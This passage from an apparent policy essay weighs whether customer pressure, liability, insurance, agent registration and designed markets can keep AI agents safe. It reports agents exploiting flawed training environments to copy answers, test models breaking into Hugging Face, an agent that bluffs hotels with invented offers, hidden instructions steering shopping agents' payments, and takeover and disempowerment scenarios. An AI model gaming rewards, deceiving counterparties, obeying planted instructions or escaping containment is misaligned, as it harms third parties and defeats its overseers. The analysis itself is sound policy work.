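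Customers may still have some indirect influence, because developers often train internal and commercial models in similar ways. OpenAI found that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their environment when their proper tools weren't working, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. A coding assistant with the same habit would annoy customers, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to correct the training. It has less commercial reason to correct a habit that appears only in hacking tests or that customers would never notice.

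### Would developers be careful anyway?

Defenders of market discipline can answer that such incidents are very rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found only four incidents in which models reached the open internet from tests meant to be simulations. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It adds that Claude never tried to hide what it had done, and in some cases tried to stop.

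This count is reassuring about everyday use, but it depends on what the search was looking for. The false police tip involved neither a hacking exercise nor a pretence of a simulation. The models' mistaken belief that nothing was real also only partly excuses their behavior. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

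The other reply is that fear of embarrassment and lawsuits makes developers careful even without pressure from customers. The incident did hurt OpenAI. By early August, its investigation had used 3 million hours of processor time. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) values that time at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, so this is only a few hours of revenue, and the computing power may have come from its existing research budget. The indirect costs were probably larger. OpenAI slowed its research to improve security and delayed the release of its Astra model, and at least one state attorney general sent it a subpoena. It was also preparing to go public, and Forlini expected its handling of the affair to influence the share price.

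These losses mean that a developer can bear part of the harm even when the victim is a stranger. They may well have made OpenAI wish it had stopped the test in June. But they arise only when somebody traces the harm to the developer and, as with faulty cars, even a large loss deters little if discovery is unlikely. Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to catch an intruder, but it still didn't know whose models had attacked it when it announced the break-in. If the attacker had been running a downloaded model anonymously, the break-in might not have embarrassed any company.

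Customers may also punish a developer for harming other people. Some will do so on principle, and others because the harm is evidence that the product could harm them too. If OpenAI's models can break into Hugging Face, they might break into a customer's systems next. This is probably the best argument that market discipline will protect third parties, although OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter of the attack.

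The argument that market competition makes AI safe is much more convincing for accidents than for harm that benefits the customer. A model that escapes its developer's control frightens buyers because it could hurt them too. An agent that bluffs hotels into giving discounts gives its owner no such reason to worry, and a competitor who hears about it may want to buy one.

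## Whether buyers can leave, and who does the choosing

A travel company that buys the bluffing agent may regret it once hotels start refusing its bookings. Getting rid of an agent is harder than returning a kettle, because the buyer has to stop paying for it, stop it from acting, undo what it has done and find something else to do the work.

### Leaving an agent

Stopping payment is usually easy, since customers who pay by usage can send fewer requests. But a refund makes up for less of the loss than it would with a faulty kettle. If an agent that costs €500 a month deletes booking records worth €1 million, refunding the month's fee covers 0.05% of the loss.

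Stopping the agent takes more work, because the company has to change the passwords it gave the agent, block the payment card and find any tasks the agent scheduled or handed to other software. If the model runs on the developer's servers, cutting off access at least stops everything that depends on it. Developers can't recall downloaded models, so outsiders have to rely on every user of a faulty one to stop running it.

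Some actions can't be reversed. A clerk can restore a deleted file from a backup or cancel a room before the deadline, but she can't take back a message that accused a hotel of fraud or a customer list that a stranger has read. The company could limit its agent to rooms with free cancellation, but those often cost more, and many useful actions have no cancellation period.

Replacing the agent may be the most expensive part of leaving. After a year, it has stored notes on which hotels answer at night and which regular customers can't manage stairs. Staff have written instructions that suit how it works and connected it to the accounts. If the company has let its clerks go, nobody can do the job by hand while the company sets up a new agent.

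These costs protect the seller from competition. Suppose that switching costs K, and that a rival agent would be better by g a month for T months, until newer models make the comparison obsolete. Switching pays only if

gT > K, or g > K/T

If switching costs €40,000 and the rival's advantage lasts a year, the rival has to be better by more than €3,333 a month to justify the switch. The agent that overpays for rooms costs the company €6,000 a month, so the company would leave if it found out. If the agent overpaid by half as much, the company would stay even if it knew. Fast progress makes leaving less attractive because the rival's advantage doesn't last as long. If it lasts only six months, the threshold rises to €6,667 a month, and the company would accept the €6,000 overpayment too.

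Heavy users of chatbot apps rarely give them up. Apptopia's monthly *Gen AI Chatbots* report (2026) followed American users between December 2025 and April 2026. About 68% of heavy users were still heavy users a month later, and almost none had stopped, whereas about half of casual users dropped out each month. These figures cover people who give up chatbots entirely, so they are weak evidence about switching between brands. Heavy users may also stay because they like the product.

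### The ChatGPT boycott

The best test so far of whether AI customers will leave for reasons other than price or quality came in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Angry users urged each other to cancel ChatGPT, and some posted guides to moving to Claude.

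*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which uses data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times Friday's number. But the app's daily US users were down only 2% from the previous week, although visits to ChatGPT's website were down 17%. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday, and on 2 March its US downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing a user's stored memories, which made switching easier.

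The same movement of users mattered much more to Anthropic than to OpenAI, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. If one in 60 ChatGPT users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have roughly doubled.

OpenAI kept the contract but changed some of its terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first defended the deal, saying it contained the same core safeguards Anthropic had asked for. On Monday he said that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reports. He also promised to add wording that ruled out intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. So OpenAI responded to angry customers and other critics within three days.

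#### What happened to user numbers

Uninstalls stayed high for at least two months. They were 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April, according to Futurism. Part of the increase came from ChatGPT having more users. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that monthly users grew by 78% over the year to April. If the two figures cover the same people, the average user was about 30% more likely to uninstall in April than a year earlier (2.32 divided by 1.78), and roughly two to three times as likely in March.

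ChatGPT also lost share to other apps, but this had started well before the deal. The table shows each app's share of daily US users among the leading chatbot apps, from the series' March, April and May issues.

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | About 4% |
| March | 38.7% | About 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share was 57% in August 2025. It fell by about 3.3 percentage points in February, when the deal was in the news for only the last day or two, and by the same amount in March. Most of the loss up to February went to Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute.

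Claude's gain lasted beyond the weekend of protest. Its daily US users peaked in June, then fell 7.0% in August alone, and by then its monthly downloads were 57% below their March high, according to Apptopia. ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. It had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News, and close to a billion by late July, according to The Information. OpenAI had planned to reach that level seven months earlier.

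User numbers also show no obvious effect from OpenAI's announcement in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports that most chatbot apps were flat or down in the US that month. In August the leading apps other than Microsoft's Copilot lost another 3.4% of their daily users, but this was their third monthly decline in a row, so the trend began before the announcement. The July and August reports don't give separate figures for ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, according to Sacra.

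#### Did the boycott cause the shift?

These figures don't show how many people left because of the Pentagon deal. Claude was already rising quickly. It ranked 124th in the US App Store on 28 January, a month before the deal, and Anthropic then ran Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Apptopia attributes Claude's success largely to a better product and campaigns to get people to install it. The analytics firm Similarweb also warned that other factors may have contributed, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*.

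The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, also began before the deal. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* dates it to January and reports that the campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures after the announcement. That is less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, and signing a petition is easier than giving up an app.

Many new Claude users kept using ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's US app users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, according to Apptopia. Apptopia found in July that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. Using a product a little less is a weak form of exit, but it still reduces revenue for a company that sells advertising or charges by usage.

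A survey by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos avoids the problems of app data. The share of American adults who said they had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. But the survey began a few days after the deal, so it has no figure from before the deal, and only 50 to 90 people in each wave said they had used Claude.

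Even if the boycott caused all of the shift, it would be limited evidence about agents. The protesters objected to a widely reported company policy, and most of them were leaving a chat app they could delete quickly. A travel company whose agent lies to hotels has no such news coverage to alert it, and would have much more to move if it switched to another agent.

The episode began when another customer, the Pentagon, left Anthropic because the company wouldn't lift two of its restrictions. A large buyer was using its market power against safeguards. At $20 a month, it takes about 830,000 subscribers to bring in $200 million a year. Defenders of market discipline can reply that the public noticed and that Anthropic gained subscribers overall. But a developer with a less famous safeguard would probably lose the contract without gaining the subscribers.

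### When an agent does the shopping

The people who deleted ChatGPT were choosing an AI for themselves. As shopping agents spread, AI systems will increasingly choose other products on people's behalf. The makers of those products will have to get agents to choose them, and whether this makes anything safer depends on which qualities the agents select for.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight real products of the same kind from Amazon, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent saw a picture of the page and chose one product for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, slightly changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".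 Because they made these changes at random, they could measure how each feature affected the agents' choices.

To measure the effects, they assumed that an agent gives each product j a score U_j, based on all these features, and chooses it with probability

e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

A feature that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The badge makes them 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%. The table shows how three changes affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

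| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents sensibly preferred cheaper and better-rated products, discounted advertising, and almost always obeyed instructions about budget, colour or brand. But where a product appeared also strongly affected their choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had about the same effect as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this bias, and it remained when they received a plain list instead of a picture.

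The models also missed clearly better offers. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 didn't choose it about 9% of the time. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 didn't choose it 28.7% of the time. A manufacturer that makes its product a little safer, and earns a slightly better rating for it, might therefore gain fewer sales than it deserves.

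Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues asked a second AI to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The new text made no significant difference in three-quarters of the cases, but in the rest the effect could be large. One phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points of market share with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

People who all use the same agent also tend to buy the same things. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models, and some stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. After such an update, a seller could lose much of its business overnight for reasons unrelated to the quality of its goods.

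The experiment had no pages with product details, and the agents usually weren't told what the customer wanted. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have probably improved, as these had improved on their predecessors. People also favour products at the top of a page, and the study did not compare the agents with human shoppers directly. But human shoppers' habits vary, while millions of copies of one model share the same habits.

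### Markets made up of agents

The sellers in the mock shop couldn't reply to buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market where both buyers and sellers used agents. In a typical run, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. A customer agent received a request, such as a meal with particular dishes, then searched for businesses, asked questions, compared offers and paid. The researchers scored the results by how much the purchases were worth to the customers, minus what they cost.

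The best models came close to the highest possible score only when the search system showed them the most suitable businesses, and did worse when they had to find those businesses themselves. All of the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Businesses in such a market would invest in answering quickly, because a business that took time to check its offer would lose the sale.

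The researchers also had some businesses cheat, for example by inventing awards or hiding instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these tricks, but hidden instructions led GPT-4o and two small downloadable models to send all their payments to the cheating businesses. Customers can therefore protect themselves by choosing the right agent, but only if they know which one it is.

Another experiment suggests that people may not know when their agent is getting them worse deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, run in December 2025, Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. After an interview with its owner, each agent negotiated by itself. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. The company also ran versions in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. The people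 with Opus got better deals, but those with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

Colleagues trading second-hand goods are a friendly market with small stakes, but the result fits the idea of a credence good. The Haiku users saw what they had bought and what it cost, but couldn't see what deal Opus would have got them. If customers can't tell that an agent bargains badly, they have no reason to leave it.

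### Agents that work for the buyer

Agents could also give buyers more power than they have ever had. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that much of the economy's structure comes from transaction costs. These are the costs of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Most of the cost is the time people spend on this work, which agents can do for very little money.

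A person who buys a house once a decade faces an estate agent who sells houses every week. An AI agent that has learned from millions of sales could give the buyer similar experience. It could read every review, check a seller's claims against other sources, ask for dozens of quotes at once, and keep bargaining long after a person would have given up. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to do especially well in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone.

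If agents consistently sent customers to the best products, firms would gain more from improving their products and less from persuasion. Product quality would also become more visible to everyone, including buyers who are too busy to compare products themselves.

The travel company could use a second agent to check the first. Having a clerk check every booking was too expensive, but if an agent can check one for €0.20, checking all 1,000 costs €200 a month and could reveal the €6,000 overpayment. This is a strong reply to the worry that nobody can see what agents do. The check works best when the second agent comes from a different developer, since two copies of the same model may both favour whatever is at the top of the page. It doesn't help the hotels unless the company asks the second agent to look for lies as well as high prices.

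Whose interests an agent serves depends partly on who provides it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which a user takes from shop to shop, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A travel site's own agent would have detailed information about the site and need no setup, but it might steer people towards the rooms that earn the site most, and they couldn't use it elsewhere. An independent agent can compare sites and makes it easier to leave any of them, but a site can block it or give it worse access.

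Sellers will also respond, and may find new ways to hide their real prices from agents, just as they now hide fees from people. Large price differences between similar goods remained even after the internet made searching easier, although many economists had expected prices to converge. Agents can also hinder each other. If every job applicant's agent sends out hundreds of personalised applications, employers have more to read and find it harder to identify the right person. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether agents will make consumers better off overall.

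Their prediction that rational agents will ignore nudges looks only half right so far. The agents in Allouah and colleagues' shop gave less weight to advertising, but a badge easily swayed them. Those agents had no information about the customer and little reason to look further. An agent that has information about its owner and can search several shops might do much better.

### If buyers lose the power to leave

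Buyers' pressure depends on a dissatisfied buyer having an alternative, money to spend and courts that will enforce the new contract. The most serious objection to relying on buyers is that AI systems could take these away.

In the most drastic version, a powerful system disables the courts and the state. Market discipline works through repeated mistakes and corrections, but nobody would be able to correct a mistake of this kind.

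Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, described slower ways for this to happen in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In one of them, AI makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure, while progress on goals that are hard to measure lags. Companies are supposed to create value for consumers, but they measure profit. At first, pursuing profit also creates value. As AI systems get better at pursuing profit, more of it comes from manipulating customers and influencing regulators. Customers still choose, but their choices increasingly reflect what the systems have persuaded them to want. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a small and reversible example of this.

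In Christiano's other story, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, because training happened to reward systems that behaved well in order to get ahead. They remain useful while that serves them. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes a few automated systems fail, and the failures spread to others that depend on them. By then, people rely so heavily on automation that they can't switch it off and recover. The travel company has the same problem on a much smaller scale, since it can't go back to clerks it no longer employs.

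*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, this dependence weakens, and so does people's influence.

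AI could reduce workers' influence as buyers even if their wages don't fall. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, workers earn 60 in wages, business owners receive the other 40, and everyone spends what they earn. Workers then account for 60% of spending, so sellers have to take care not to lose them. If AI raises output to 1,000 while total wages stay at 60, workers can buy as much as before, but they account for only 6% of spending. Firms will mostly compete to supply the owners and one another, for instance with computer chips and power stations. If wages also fell, workers would have even less influence.

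Competition drives this process. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions will have higher costs than one that lets AI make them, and so may lose its customers. Those customers may include the people whose jobs are disappearing. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce one another, because firms that no longer need people can use their wealth to influence the governments that might have protected those people.

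Hanson replies that change will be gradual and that power will stay spread among many rivals. He thinks one AI is unlikely to suddenly pull far ahead of the others. A system that tried to disable the courts would then face other capable systems, whose owners need courts as much as anyone. People could also correct smaller problems as they arose, long before any system was strong enough to take over. The July break-in gives his view some support, since Hugging Face's own AI helped detect the attack.

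Having many competing AI systems protects people less if the systems share a flaw and all fail at once. Gradual change helps only if people can see where it is leading. In Christiano's first story, the usual measures keep improving while things get worse.

Hanson's reply is also weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because the process they describe is already gradual and depends on having many rivals. He needs a different argument here, and he offered one in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*. He compared a future with far more capable robots to a country where someone might retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need their neighbours to respect property and the law. Retired people today do keep their influence as buyers, and cruise companies compete hard for their money even though it no longer comes from work.

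The comparison shows that income from wages isn't essential to market discipline. But retirees live among working people who expect to retire and who vote for governments that protect pensions. It is less clear who would protect a whole population of retirees from firms and governments that didn't need them. They would also need something to live on. Someone who owns shares in AI companies could still be a valued customer, but most people own few shares or none. Hanson has suggested insurance that would pay out if machines took most jobs, but people would have to buy it while they still earned wages.

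## Liability, insurance, certification and agreements between developers

Insurance is also a proposed substitute for buyers' pressure where buyers can't make AI safer or have no reason to. Other proposals include liability law, certificates for AI agents, licensed private inspectors, specially designed markets and agreements among developers to slow down. Most of them would meet some of the five conditions for market discipline but leave others unmet.

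### What a firm can pay

Liability makes the buyer bear the cost of harm to others, either directly or through the price. If the hotels can recover from the travel company the €30 a month that its careless agent costs them, the company loses more than the €10 it saves by using that agent. If the hotels can sue the developer instead, the developer has to charge about €30 more for the careless agent, and the company will buy the careful one. Polinsky and Shavell count this effect on prices among the benefits of liability.

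But a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose the €30 is the average cost of a rare disaster. Each month the careless agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out a hotel group's reservations, which would cost the group €300,000. If the travel company has only €60,000, it will pay that much and go bankrupt. Its expected bill is therefore €6 a month, so it still gains €4 by being careless.

More generally, let p be the monthly chance of the disaster, L the loss, A the amount the firm can pay, and q the chance that the victim can prove who was responsible. Liability makes the careful agent the cheaper choice only if

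q × p × min(L, A) > 10

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. If proof is certain, the firm needs at least €100,000 for the threat to work. The table shows some other cases.

| Damages owed | Firm can pay | Chance of proof | Expected monthly bill | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €300,000 | €300,000 | Certain | €30 | Careful |
| €300,000 | €60,000 | Certain | €6 | Careless |
| €300,000 | €300,000 | One in five | €6 | Careless |
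| €1.5 million | €1.5 million | One in five | €30 | Careful |
| €1.5 million | €300,000 | One in five | €6 | Careless |

The last two rows show punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and can make up for cases that nobody traces back to the firm. They don't help if the firm has already run out of money.

One argument for suing large developers instead of travel companies is that the developers can pay far more. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, adds that developers are usually best placed to prevent harm because they choose the training data, design and safeguards. He would hold users responsible to the extent that they understand the risks. For example, a doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate should bear some of the blame.

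Liability can also work when a developer lacks control over its product, because the developer may decide not to sell an agent it can't make safe if it expects to pay enough in damages.

### Is an AI agent a product?

Under strict liability, people injured by a product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. In American law this applies mainly to manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor in one car. If the whole design is dangerous, the victim usually has to show that a safer design was reasonably possible. Most AI errors come from training, which courts would usually treat as part of the design, so Herbosch expects strict liability to apply rarely. He suggests treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect.

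Otherwise victims have to prove negligence and show that it caused their loss, which is hard when even a well-trained agent makes mistakes. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases. If careful training would have had a 40% chance of preventing a hotel's €9,000 loss, the developer would owe the hotel €3,600.

American software makers have mostly avoided such claims. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that they sell software "as-is" under contracts that disclaim liability, and that courts struggle to decide how much care a programmer owes. The essay suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each business use of an agent. In return for protection from lawsuits, a developer might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. Buyers could learn something about safety from such offers, because covering an unreliable agent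 is expensive. The contracts could also include compensation for outsiders. But one reader objected that the hard question is what a careless developer owes someone with whom it has no contract (a hotel, for example, never agreed to the travel company's terms).

The European Union has gone further with a new product liability directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for financial losses. Someone injured by a medical agent could therefore claim, but a hotel could not claim for rooms that a booking agent left empty. Financial losses are the most likely harm from a booking agent, and customers can't count on sellers to cover them voluntarily. ActuIA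 reports, for example, that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear an AI agent's losses.

The EU considered a separate law that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI developer's fault caused their loss, but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the summer's incidents have revived the debate, including over harm that AI systems cause during testing. Product liability is little help with such harm because a model under test has not yet reached the market. Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing the proposal back. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member quoted in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

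### Lessons from human agents

Agency law has long required people who act for others, such as estate agents, to stay within the authority their client gave them and put the client's interests first. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying these rules directly to AI agents, because incentives and penalties designed for people do not suit software. They instead use agency law to identify harms to avoid, then look for engineering solutions.

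One solution is to limit the requests that other systems will accept from an agent. Programs communicate through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which accept only certain commands. A payment service could refuse any charge above €500 until a person confirms it, and a booking system could offer agents no command for deleting records. Such limits improve control over the agent without requiring changes to the agent itself. They work less well when the agent can write freely, because an email system doesn't check whether a message to a hotel is true. They also depend on agents using the permitted interfaces, which OpenAI's models did not do in July.

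Desai and Riedl also find that current alignment methods have no equivalent of the duty of loyalty. A loyal booking agent wouldn't favour a website because the agent's developer earned a commission there. Loyalty would protect buyers from harm they can't see, but it wouldn't protect the hotels, and an agent trained only to be loyal might bluff them even harder.

The proposal doesn't release businesses from responsibility. Desai and Riedl mention a case in which Air Canada was liable for bad advice that its chatbot gave a passenger. A travel company would have trouble persuading a court that it wasn't responsible for its agent's promises.

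### Penalties for near misses

The limit on what firms can pay matters most for catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), points out that if an AI killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and no plausible insurance policy would cover them. He therefore proposes punitive damages, so that developers take account of harm for which nobody could collect damages.

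Hanson offers a formula for such damages in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control before they notice. Hanson considers this unlikely but expects that any such disaster would have many near misses, in which an AI tries something similar and fails. He would make developers pay for harm in these cases even if they had been careful:

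D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages owed and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed extra amount and F is a multiplier greater than 1, both set by lawmakers. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
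- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Suppose M is €1 million and F is 2. If an agent deceives people and steals data worth €1 million, three of the signs are present and its owner owes €16 million. If all eight were present, the owner would owe €512 million. Hanson would also require anyone at substantial risk of owing damages this large to prove that they could pay, through insurance if necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more worried about this scenario than Hanson, said he could see such rules helping if countries enforced them worldwide.

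The formula gives developers a reason to prevent small disasters that resemble large ones. But developers might remove the warning signs and leave the danger, for example by training a model not to attempt thefts that would probably fail. The formula also depends on near misses being reasonably common and causing someone harm that a court can measure.

Hyperdimensional argues that liability only weakly influences how managers handle extreme risks, because they tend to put such losses out of their minds. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, which discusses oil spills and hurricanes, recommends combining liability, regulation, insurance and other measures to suit the particular danger. That seems sensible for AI too, since a company that ignores the risk of a very unlikely lawsuit may still respond to a monthly insurance bill.

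### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance covers damages that a firm's own assets could not. If the travel company must carry €300,000 of cover, a fair premium is €30 a month for the careless agent and nothing for the careful one, assuming the careful one never causes this disaster. Including the premium, the careful agent is then €20 a month cheaper.

But the insurer has to know which agent the company uses. If half of its clients use the careless agent and it can't tell them apart, it will charge everyone €15, and each client will still save €10 by being careless. Insurance then makes matters worse, because the company no longer has even its own €60,000 at stake. To change the company's choice, the insurer must charge at least €10 more for the careless agent. It therefore needs visibility, as buyers do, but it can demand logs and tests that an ordinary buyer wouldn't think to request.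 It can also compare claims across clients, because if 10,000 clients use the careless agent, one of them will suffer the disaster about once a month.

That calculation assumes the failures happen separately. If a faulty update caused the disaster at all 10,000 companies on the same day, the claims would total €3 billion, or more than 800 years of fair premiums. Insurers can cope with large losses if they don't all happen at once, but many of an AI developer's customers run the same model, so one fault could affect them all at the same time.

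In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some kinds of professional and management liability. A business that adopts an agent may therefore lack protection it thought it had.

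Specialist firms sell cover for some of these risks. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, insures companies against claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot was wrong 5% of the time in that assessment, the company is covered only if the error rate later rises.

### Certificates for agents

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. Outside auditors check a company's safeguards, and testers try to make its agent leak data, invent facts or take harmful actions. The testers repeat these tests at least every three months, which matters because developers often replace their models.

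Such a certificate improves visibility because a travel company could never run enough tests itself. It provides more information about an agent than the better-known ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which confirms that an organisation has procedures for managing AI but doesn't measure how often its agent lies.

Insurers and certifiers mainly look for problems that could lead to a claim. If the hotels never discover that the travel company's agent invents rival offers, they won't file a claim, so an insurer has little financial reason to test for this. Certification also doesn't enable a developer to fix the faults that tests reveal.

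### Registered agents and licensed inspectors

A hotel can claim compensation only if it knows whose agent harmed it. Gillian Hadfield, who wrote the survey of agent economies with Koh, has worked with others on proposals to register agents, much as governments register companies and cars. Each agent's identity would be linked to a person or company responsible for what it does. Hotels could then refuse unregistered agents and look up the owner of a registered agent that had lied to them.

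Registration raises q, the chance of proof in the liability formula. If the travel company can pay the full €300,000, raising that chance from one in five to one in two increases its expected bill from €6 to €15, which makes the careful agent cheaper. Registration also helps hotels share their experiences with particular agents, so it could give third parties some of the power customers have.

But a registry depends on people and businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Someone running a downloaded model could leave it unregistered, and refusing to deal with an agent doesn't stop it from breaking into a computer. A copied or stolen identity could also put the blame on the wrong company.

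Hadfield has also proposed "regulatory markets", most fully with Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. A government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of harmful errors, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheap and effective methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets. This could bring more technical skill to regulation than a government department could hire.

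Hyperdimensional describes a related bargain, in which developers accept a regulator in exchange for protection from lawsuits. The regulator could be a private body like FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers.

New York's garages were also licensed private inspectors, and competing for drivers made them more lenient despite the state's audits. AI developers might likewise choose the most lenient regulator. A government could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning regulators at random and paying them from a common fund, but the regulators would then have less reason to compete on cost. The government would also have to measure the results itself. This is feasible for harms such as deleted files but much harder for rare catastrophes, because even a careless regulator would usually have none on its record.

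### Markets designed for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes another option, which is to design the market in which agents operate. They are mainly concerned that very capable AI may first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills, rather than as a single system. One agent might find information, another analyse it and a third act on it, so together they could do things that none could do alone. Testing each agent separately might then miss the danger.

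The paper recommends markets that are partly or completely closed off from the ordinary economy. Each agent would have an identity that nobody can forge, linked to an accountable owner, and a reputation based on its record. The operators would monitor transactions and could halt trading when something went wrong, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. The paper also proposes safety standards for individual agents and regulation from outside the market.

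In a market for hotel rooms, each travel company could leave a deposit and lose part of it if its agent held a room and cancelled late. If a cancellation costs the hotel €30, a €30 charge would make the company bear the whole loss without a lawsuit. The market could also keep a record of every offer, so a hotel could check whether a competitor had really quoted a lower price.

This would repair several conditions at once. Owners and hotels could see more of what agents do, the buyer would bear some of the harm, and a halt in trading would let everyone get out quickly. The main difficulty is keeping agents inside. Companies will want to use an open market if it is cheaper or faster, and in July OpenAI's models got out of an environment meant to contain them. The market's operator would also have a lot of power, and would need a reason to use it for the hotels as well as for its largest customers.

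### Giving agents something to lose

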